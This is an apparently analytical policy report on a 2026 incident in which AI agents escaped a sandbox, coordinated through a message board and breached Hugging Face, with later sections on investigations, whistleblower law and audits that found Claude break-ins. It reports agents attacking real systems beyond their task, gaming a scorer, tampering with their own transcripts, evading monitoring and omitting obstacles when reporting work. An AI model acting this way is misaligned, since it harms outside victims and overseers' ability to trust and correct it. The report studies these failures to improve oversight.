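OpenAI does not appear to have needed anyone outside the company to approve the restart. It set the conditions, judged that it had met them and announced the result on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The monitoring flaw matters a great deal for escalation because nobody is paged about an unmonitored action.

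### The model OpenAI held back

On Monday 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported a milder explanation from OpenAI, which said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

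OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, although its Preparedness Framework mainly uses capability thresholds, which neither account mentions. According to the Times article carried by DT Next, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Executives accepted a delay, though months earlier they had put the release schedule ahead of the two employees' concerns.

By then, OpenAI had suffered a famous breach and had already stopped training. The researchers also presumably had test results on a specific model, which are harder to dismiss than a complaint about how the company runs its tests. The decision shows that a warning could stop a release at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence that a warning would do so in a year without a major incident, or without test results to support it.

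*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI on 20 July, describes how the company had earlier paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to write new tests. Staff could therefore pause a model that misbehaved in everyday internal use, but they let the hacking tests continue that same summer.

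GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's system card, which reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may well be better than the shelved one. But without a published standard for honest reporting, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough to meet OpenAI's standard or OpenAI lowered it.

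The card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi concluded that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. He grants that monitors like OpenAI's, which see both the reasoning and the actions, can still catch particular attempts. Still, the company relies on this system to trigger its pages and deadlines, and the system seems to become a little less reliable with each new model.

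### What the other labs have published

Anthropic took a different public position on August 14, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That position isn't necessarily less careful, because a company with good enough safeguards has less need to stop. But it depends on somebody noticing when staff aren't following the safeguards.

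The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. This fills a gap in OpenAI's August plan, since an employee could use the process to report that a promised monitor wasn't running. But the published text set no deadline for an answer and gave the person reporting no power to pause the work in the meantime.

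OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's channel therefore cover different failures, and a lab needs both. A 30-minute page suits an agent that is breaking out now, when an anonymous report to an officer would be far too slow. The anonymous report is better for a dispute about whether a policy is being followed, where a 30-minute page would make no sense.

Google and Meta published less about this stage. The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework mostly concern what to do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Under Meta's framework, the company stops developing a model that reaches the highest level if it can't reduce the risk. Neither framework sets a time limit for responding to an alert from a test in progress, and both companies' models have since attacked outside systems during tests. The companies may have good internal procedures, but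 outsiders can't hold them to procedures that aren't public.

### Routes outside management

A better paging system won't help if management hears a warning and rejects it. Employees told the Times that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not closely involved in security, so an unhappy employee would be complaining about the same executives who make the daily decisions. The employee can then go to the board, an anonymous hotline or a government agency, and how safe that is depends on the law.

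California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

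The first ground is narrow because a catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about poorly monitored tests in the spring of 2026 would have struggled to show that. The second ground is more promising because a large developer breaks the Act if it doesn't comply with its own published framework. An employee who can show that the company is breaking a specific promise in its framework has a fairly strong claim to protection. Vague frameworks therefore weaken employees' protection, as well as being hard for outsiders to check.

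SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors and most engineers, including, perhaps, an engineer on another team who comes across a message board. The Act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either, so the people who spoke to The New York Times had no protection under it.

The Act requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer has to update the employee every month on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses at least once a quarter. Warnings therefore reach the board without management deciding whether to mention them, but they can arrive late. Agents first got onto the internet through OpenAI's package server on 26 May, and the breach of Hugging Face began 46 days later, so a board that relied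 on quarterly reports could have heard about the first event after the second.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It requires a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. From 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach, it covers reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission opened an anonymous tool for reporting such violations in November 2025. But the report has to concern a violation of EU law, and someone employed in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce the protection against a Californian employer.

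The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would suit OpenAI's two employees better than either. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it would cover contractors.

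A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in Congress in July 2026 and would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to CNBC's *OpenAI tightens controls*. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. OpenAI could already shut down its models in June, but the staff on call thought it didn't need to.

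These laws protect people who raise a warning, but none requires the person who hears it to stop anything. A retaliation case also takes months or years. The laws would have been too slow to help with the message board, but they are better suited to a complaint about months of unmonitored testing.

### Stopping too often and stopping too late

OpenAI says its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the breach, it stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. Few managers want to disrupt research this much over a false alarm.

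Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on its cost, *C*, the loss from a breach, *L*, and the probability *p* that the alert is real and that pausing would prevent the breach. Pausing pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This range understates *L* because it excludes staff time, delayed research and all of Hugging Face's losses. If pausing one run for half a day costs $50,000 (an invented figure), the pause pays for itself when *p* is above 1.25 per cent at the lower estimate, or 0.33 per cent at the higher. On these figures, staff should pause even if 79 out of 80 alerts turn out to be harmless.

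Frequent false alerts can make stopping cost more than it saves, even though that comparison seems to clearly favor stopping. Suppose the monitors send 20 severe alerts a week and only one a year is real. OpenAI would spend $52 million a year on pauses to avoid a loss of $15 million at most. After a thousand false alerts, its staff would also learn to disregard them, including the real one. They would start looking for reasons to call an alert false within the half-hour.

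Better alerts would help, and so would cheaper pauses. If a pause cost $10,000 because it lasted only an hour and affected only one run, those thousand pauses would cost about $10 million, which is worth paying at the higher estimate. This is the best argument for the tools OpenAI was building to halt one kind of test at a time, since a lab will rarely pause a test if it has to stop all the others too.

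A company that does its own calculation will also underestimate the loss from a breach if it leaves out what the victims lose, while it bears the whole cost of a pause. If Hugging Face lost as much as OpenAI spent, the true *L* is twice what OpenAI would count, and OpenAI should pause at half the probability. Competition makes this worse. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different approaches could put them on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. An executive who stops the work faces an immediate cost and has to explain the late model to investors, to prevent a breach that may never happen.

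For at least the first few hours, the power to stop a run should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the release date. A mistaken pause of that length wastes some of a lab's computing time. OpenAI can involve its executives, and perhaps its board, only when a pause would last days or cover the whole company, because the losses would then be large enough to justify a debate.

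## Investigations after the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research each published a detailed account of the breach within seven weeks. The accounts agree on most of what the agents did but differ on the agents' goals. None gives an outsider's view of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue on 27 June or restarted them on 7 July. METR and Redwood were the only outside team to publish findings from inside OpenAI, and the questions they agreed to answer did not cover those decisions.

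### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face was the first to publish, with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. In late July it published a forensic timeline that ran to 23 printed pages, according to Fortune (2026).

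The investigators' two main sources were Hugging Face's own server logs and logs from the outside sandbox on Modal that the agents had taken over and used as a base. By matching the two, the investigators could connect an agent's commands with their effects on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had encrypted many of their files and split them into pieces, and Hugging Face used open-weight AI models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is roughly 160 recovered actions an hour for four and a half days.

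A victim's logs are much better evidence of what an intruder did than of who the intruder was. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" throughout the passages that Schneier and Willison quote. METR and Redwood, who had OpenAI's records, counted hundreds of agents, and The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report* gives the exact figure as 688.

OpenAI also contributed to the timeline, since Hugging Face could hardly have described the escape from OpenAI's sandbox without its help. Hugging Face had a reason to make the attacker look formidable, because the agents got in through weaknesses in its systems. But as Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face's team accepted that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, and thought the main difference was speed.

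### How the two companies found they had the same case

On 19 July and part of 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same agents without knowing it. This changed when OpenAI asked about a set of credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them.

A matching credential suggested that the two companies were investigating one incident but did not prove it. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials in public, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI wrote that the match made a single incident "possible". Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in which OpenAI had found the files. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use either, and would have been extremely unlikely to use both along with the same credentials.

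Neither company could see this from its own records, but a short conversation between them settled the question. METR found that Hugging Face's systems had turned some of the agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers wouldn't have looked like evidence of an attack. OpenAI knew its own hostname but couldn't see that it appeared in a victim's logs. Companies that have been broken into often share lists of suspicious addresses and accounts for this reason.

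### OpenAI's report

OpenAI had by far the best access to the evidence, since it had the training records, the agents' reasoning, the network logs and the staff who had been on call. It searched millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. Its technical report of 26 August therefore covers events from early May onwards that nobody else could have reconstructed.

OpenAI was also investigating itself. It brought in CrowdStrike to validate "key findings" but didn't list them when it described the firm's role, so readers can't tell which claims CrowdStrike checked. CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement after a breach, partly because it can help them keep the experts' work confidential if someone sues. The arrangement doesn't suggest that CrowdStrike's checks were poor, but it makes them less useful to the public.

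In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. METR has supplied some of the models' reasoning, but nobody has supplied the employees' reasoning, which matters more for judging how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

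### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked without payment at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
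- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to their behaviour

By the end, the investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research prototype and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

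OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied transcripts that its staff had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. This method tends to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. The investigators pointed out problems with the data after each of their first two visits, and OpenAI invited them back both times. They did not get transcripts chosen by a simple search for message board use until the third visit, when they received 1,196.

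The investigation ran past its planned two days, and the extra time corrected a major misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in a group project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of the most important coordinator in the incident. One agent of that name had founded the board, and its successor had sent out hundreds of assignments.

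To check how complete the final data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. They don't report how many messages they traced, but if it was 98, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 93 to almost 100 per cent. Still, the check is sensible, and it means that the findings probably don't depend on a selection OpenAI made.

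| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 9–13 July | Early May to late July | 26 June–13 July, nearly all from 7 July |
| Main evidence | Its own server logs and logs from the agents' outside base | Internal records, including training | Transcripts, the message board, interviews |
| OpenAI's influence | Contributed information | Investigated itself, with CrowdStrike validating some findings | Set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data, could remove non-public information |
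| Largest gap | What happened inside OpenAI | Why staff made their decisions | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |

### Transcripts as evidence

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, so a transcript may not be accurate. The cases that METR found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators noted that more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. Investigators can check transcripts against records that an agent can't reach, such as a victim's server logs, as Hugging Face did for the attack itself. METR's team had only OpenAI's data, and could ask for more of it but couldn't search the company's systems.

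The agents' written reasoning is probably more trustworthy than the record of their commands, because they showed no sign of trying to alter it. They openly discussed their plans to deceive the automated scorer. An agent's stated reason might still not be the real cause of its behaviour, but these agents at least weren't writing for a human audience.

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out passages for people to check. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warned that this might have made the attackers look more reasonable or better organised than they were.

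Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have noticed it. It would have been better to repeat part of the analysis with another company's model and compare the answers, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its unpublished transcripts to a competitor.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and it described the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the tasks.

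According to METR, within hours of the main board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its AI judge to reject any flag they hadn't captured through the assigned flaw. They wanted to know how the judge worked so that they could make a fake success look real to it.

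On 9 July the agent that had founded the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's runs on CyberGym, a related benchmark. It asked the other agents whether anyone had a login. They hoped that records of earlier test runs would contain clues about the scoring. The founder's successor hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also host the programs the agents were supposed to attack, which would have let them swap in easier ones. It seems to have dropped the idea when the others found no connection.

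METR believes OpenAI never turned on the scoring judge that the agents treated as a risk. If so, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night, without accessing Hugging Face at all.

METR's version is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going for three more days. METR also quotes the reasoning its version rests on, which OpenAI mostly doesn't. But the two accounts overlap. Agents asked one another on 8 July for public material about the tests on Hugging Face, and during the attack they took private CyberGym files, which might have contained solutions as well as clues about scoring. OpenAI also mentions that agents tried to trick the evaluator, but treats this separately from the motive for the attack.

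OpenAI's explanation is simpler, and people still repeat it. Even in an article about METR's findings, Jasper Jackson and Celia Ford of the newsletter Transformer wrote that the agents attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers".

The agents' motive affects what a lab should fix. If they attacked only to get answers, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the incentive. It would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the marker. A stricter marker could even have made things worse, since these agents attacked because they believed they faced one.

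OpenAI's test scores may also be too high because the judge was missing. In tests by the benchmark's creators, GPT-5.5 would have scored 75 per cent higher without the judge. OpenAI may have corrected for this in some other way, but a lab that counts every correct flag can't tell a skilled model from one that has worked out how to generate flags.

### Why they went so far

OpenAI attributed the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

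The best supported cause is the impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks, out of 898, made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by its size gives

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The true number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198, because METR gives an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, or about 270 to 360 tasks. Both figures could be right if models had "solved" some impossible tasks by using a different flaw from the assigned one, which OpenAI would not have noticed without the judge.

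Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI had spread 30,000 agents (an invented but plausible number) evenly across the tasks, about 6,600 would have had an unsolved one, but only 1,200 agents in total used the board.

The second cause OpenAI identifies is persistence. The company had trained the prototype to keep working on hard problems, and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. Agents with larger budgets joined the board more often. OpenAI's explanation is that agents turned to more extreme methods the longer they failed. This is plausible, but some increase would appear even if their behaviour never changed. An agent with a constant 1 per cent chance of finding the board each hour would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it in 10 hours and a 39 per cent chance in 50. A limit on running time would reduce the risk under either explanation,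 but only OpenAI's implies that an agent becomes more dangerous the longer it runs.

The third cause OpenAI gives is the messages agents sent one another, and METR's findings strongly support it. They describe group behaviour that a lab would not see if it tested agents one at a time. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

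OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in training and found that it had rewarded models for completing tasks in ways it never intended. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to where the original was stored and copied it exactly. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of it and changed the post's time. Both agents were rewarded. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and OpenAI reported that both cheating and this kind of probing increased during training runs that contributed to the prototype.

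The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off.

This explanation fits what is known about reinforcement learning, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. A rise during training is weaker evidence than a comparison with the same model trained without the faulty tasks. METR's team couldn't question the prototype, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

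METR's figures allow a rough comparison of the two models. The prototype accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set, and Sol for 122. If 95 per cent of the 688 attackers ran on the prototype, then about 61 per cent of its agents that used the board joined the attack, compared with about 28 per cent of Sol's. The percentages are approximate, and the agents ran at different times with different budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It suggests that the choice of model mattered, and that a model OpenAI sells to the public was capable of joining the attack when its safeguards were off.

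OpenAI has since moved away from calling the breach an outlier. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, the company said on 25 September that it had first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but now understood that "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" had driven it. By then OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about other unexpected activity by its models, but it still considered the breach the most severe case.

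At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so the attack may have ended largely by luck.

### Who set the terms

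The policy analyst Peter Wildeford and others objected that OpenAI had set the terms on which outsiders could investigate it. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of METR's investigation "terrifying".

The investigators worked under restrictive terms. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so some of the others are paraphrased. OpenAI also asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym had contributed, which was a reasonable question but invited an answer that put some of the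 responsibility on a benchmark from outside the company.

METR disclosed all this and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In a footnote, METR said the investigators had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. METR had also accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. This wasn't income, but the investigation couldn't have gone ahead on the same scale without it.

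The objection applies most strongly to what the investigators were not allowed to examine. It is a weaker reason to doubt their findings, because much of what they found embarrassed OpenAI. A company seeking a flattering report would be unlikely to have invited the investigators back twice to correct their data, or to have let them reveal that it had left out the benchmark's check for cheating.

As the footnote suggests, METR continues to depend on companies inviting it back, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to commission the next. Refusing payment protects METR from financial pressure but doesn't remove this dependence. In November, METR signed a further agreement to assess OpenAI's systems.

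### An investigation without permission

Independent findings from Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, emerged on 25 September, but they concerned government websites, not the Hugging Face breach. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported Transluce's finding that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a site belonging to the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

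Five days later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published the evidence in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. The eleven authors included researchers from Transluce and MIT. The paper also reported a second failed attempt, against Library and Archives Canada, and found no case in which agents had reached information that wasn't already public.

Cable and colleagues needed nothing from OpenAI because they used data from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests and fetch pages. OpenAI therefore could not limit the dates they studied, choose their transcripts or edit their quotations.

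Investigators working from public traces could choose which events to study, but they couldn't see who had launched the agents, or why. Transluce acknowledged that it could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. METR, by contrast, had excellent evidence about what the agents were thinking but little control over which events it could study. Ideally, investigators would use public traces to decide which incidents to ask about, then use internal records to explain them.

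### The air-accident model

Air-accident investigators are independent and have access to the evidence. After an airline crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can take possession of the wreckage and flight recorders and subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part, because they know the aircraft best. But NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board determines the probable cause.

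Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for a company to be frank. OpenAI had no such protection, so anything it published about its staff's decisions could help someone suing it. That may be part of why it published so little about them.

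In an earlier post, METR had proposed something closer to this model for AI, describing how an independent team could investigate agents' tendencies after an incident. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation resemble questions from that proposal. The investigation left out three important ones: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and how a developer could correct it. The last concerns the root cause. Air investigators wouldn't consider a crash report finished if it described the crash minute by minute but didn't explain how the faulty part came to be on the aircraft.

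The comparison with crash investigations has limits. A crash is hard to hide, whereas nobody outside OpenAI would have known that its agents were responsible if the company had kept quiet and Hugging Face hadn't recognised the hostname. Major crash investigations often take a year or more, and a lab may replace its model several times in that period. A public agency would also need people who can analyse a thousand long transcripts, and most of those people work for the companies or depend on them for access.

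Two features of the model could be adopted sooner. One is a recorder that the system under investigation can't alter, which would resolve most doubts about transcripts. The other is a legal duty for companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, so that investigators needn't worry about being invited back.

### Official inquiries

Unlike METR, governments can compel evidence. California has gone furthest. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated the breach and sued OpenAI in November. The complaint contains allegations, not findings, but if the case continues, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including the people who were on call on 27 June. This evidence could fill the largest gap in the published accounts, unless the two sides settle first.

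US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach can't have been the original reason for it.

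Unlike an accident investigation, these inquiries don't have to explain why a model behaved as it did. A prosecutor looks for violations of the law, and a senator looks for grounds for new legislation. Either may still uncover important documents.

### Duties to report an incident

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for reporting incidents to regulators. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the rule applied and that the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

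| Rule | Deadline | Date for this breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| The EU's Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware | 25 July |

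OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, so it would have had little trouble meeting any of these dates, though it is less clear that it was required to meet them.

California developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it is a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which happened here. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

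OpenAI's agents got round controls and tried to deceive an automated scorer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. But a lawyer could argue that fooling a scorer isn't the same as subverting a developer's monitoring, or that the breach didn't show a catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't use public records requests to find out whether OpenAI reported the breach, because the Act exempts these reports. The state must publish an anonymised summary of them each year from 2027.

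The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the five-day deadline. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, as The Next Web pointed out. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, however, so OpenAI may have had to report its part in the attack. The duty would then depend, oddly, on the 5 per cent of attackers that ran on Sol, although the other 95 per cent did most of the damage.

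None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the events of May and June, because the agents had not yet done enough harm to meet their definitions. The aviation industry treats such near misses as some of its most useful evidence. Airlines must report serious incidents even when nobody is hurt, and American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI labs would have let OpenAI's on-call staff report the June scan without first deciding that it was an emergency.

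## Audits that found earlier incidents

Someone at OpenAI learned of the network scan of 27 June, but other incidents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, went unnoticed for months. The Hugging Face breach prompted labs to run *look-back audits*, which are searches of old test records for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. In the summer of 2026, these audits found break-ins that neither the labs nor the victims had known about, the earliest from January.

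### How the search works

Auditors can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts themselves, so they begin with the runs in which an incident was possible, such as those where the model might have had internet access. An automated filter can then search those runs for simple traces like public web addresses. An AI model reads the transcripts the filter flags, and people check the worst cases.

Audits often find incidents that were missed because nobody was monitoring live. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security drive it began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

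Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually identified seven runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. If it had reviewed a random 1 per cent of its transcripts (an invented figure), the chance of the sample including at least one of the seven would have been

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.07

A 10 per cent sample would have had about a 52 per cent chance of including at least one incident, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. A lab that believed its tests were offline also had little reason to search them for attacks on real companies until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July gave it a strong one.

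### Anthropic's first three cases

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had access and identified three incidents by the next day, according to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April.

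All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most damage. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason.

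Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later reasoned its way past this objection, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

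When the third model, an internal research prototype, couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later determined that the cloud account it was in had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

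### The case the first search missed

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling files for METR. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

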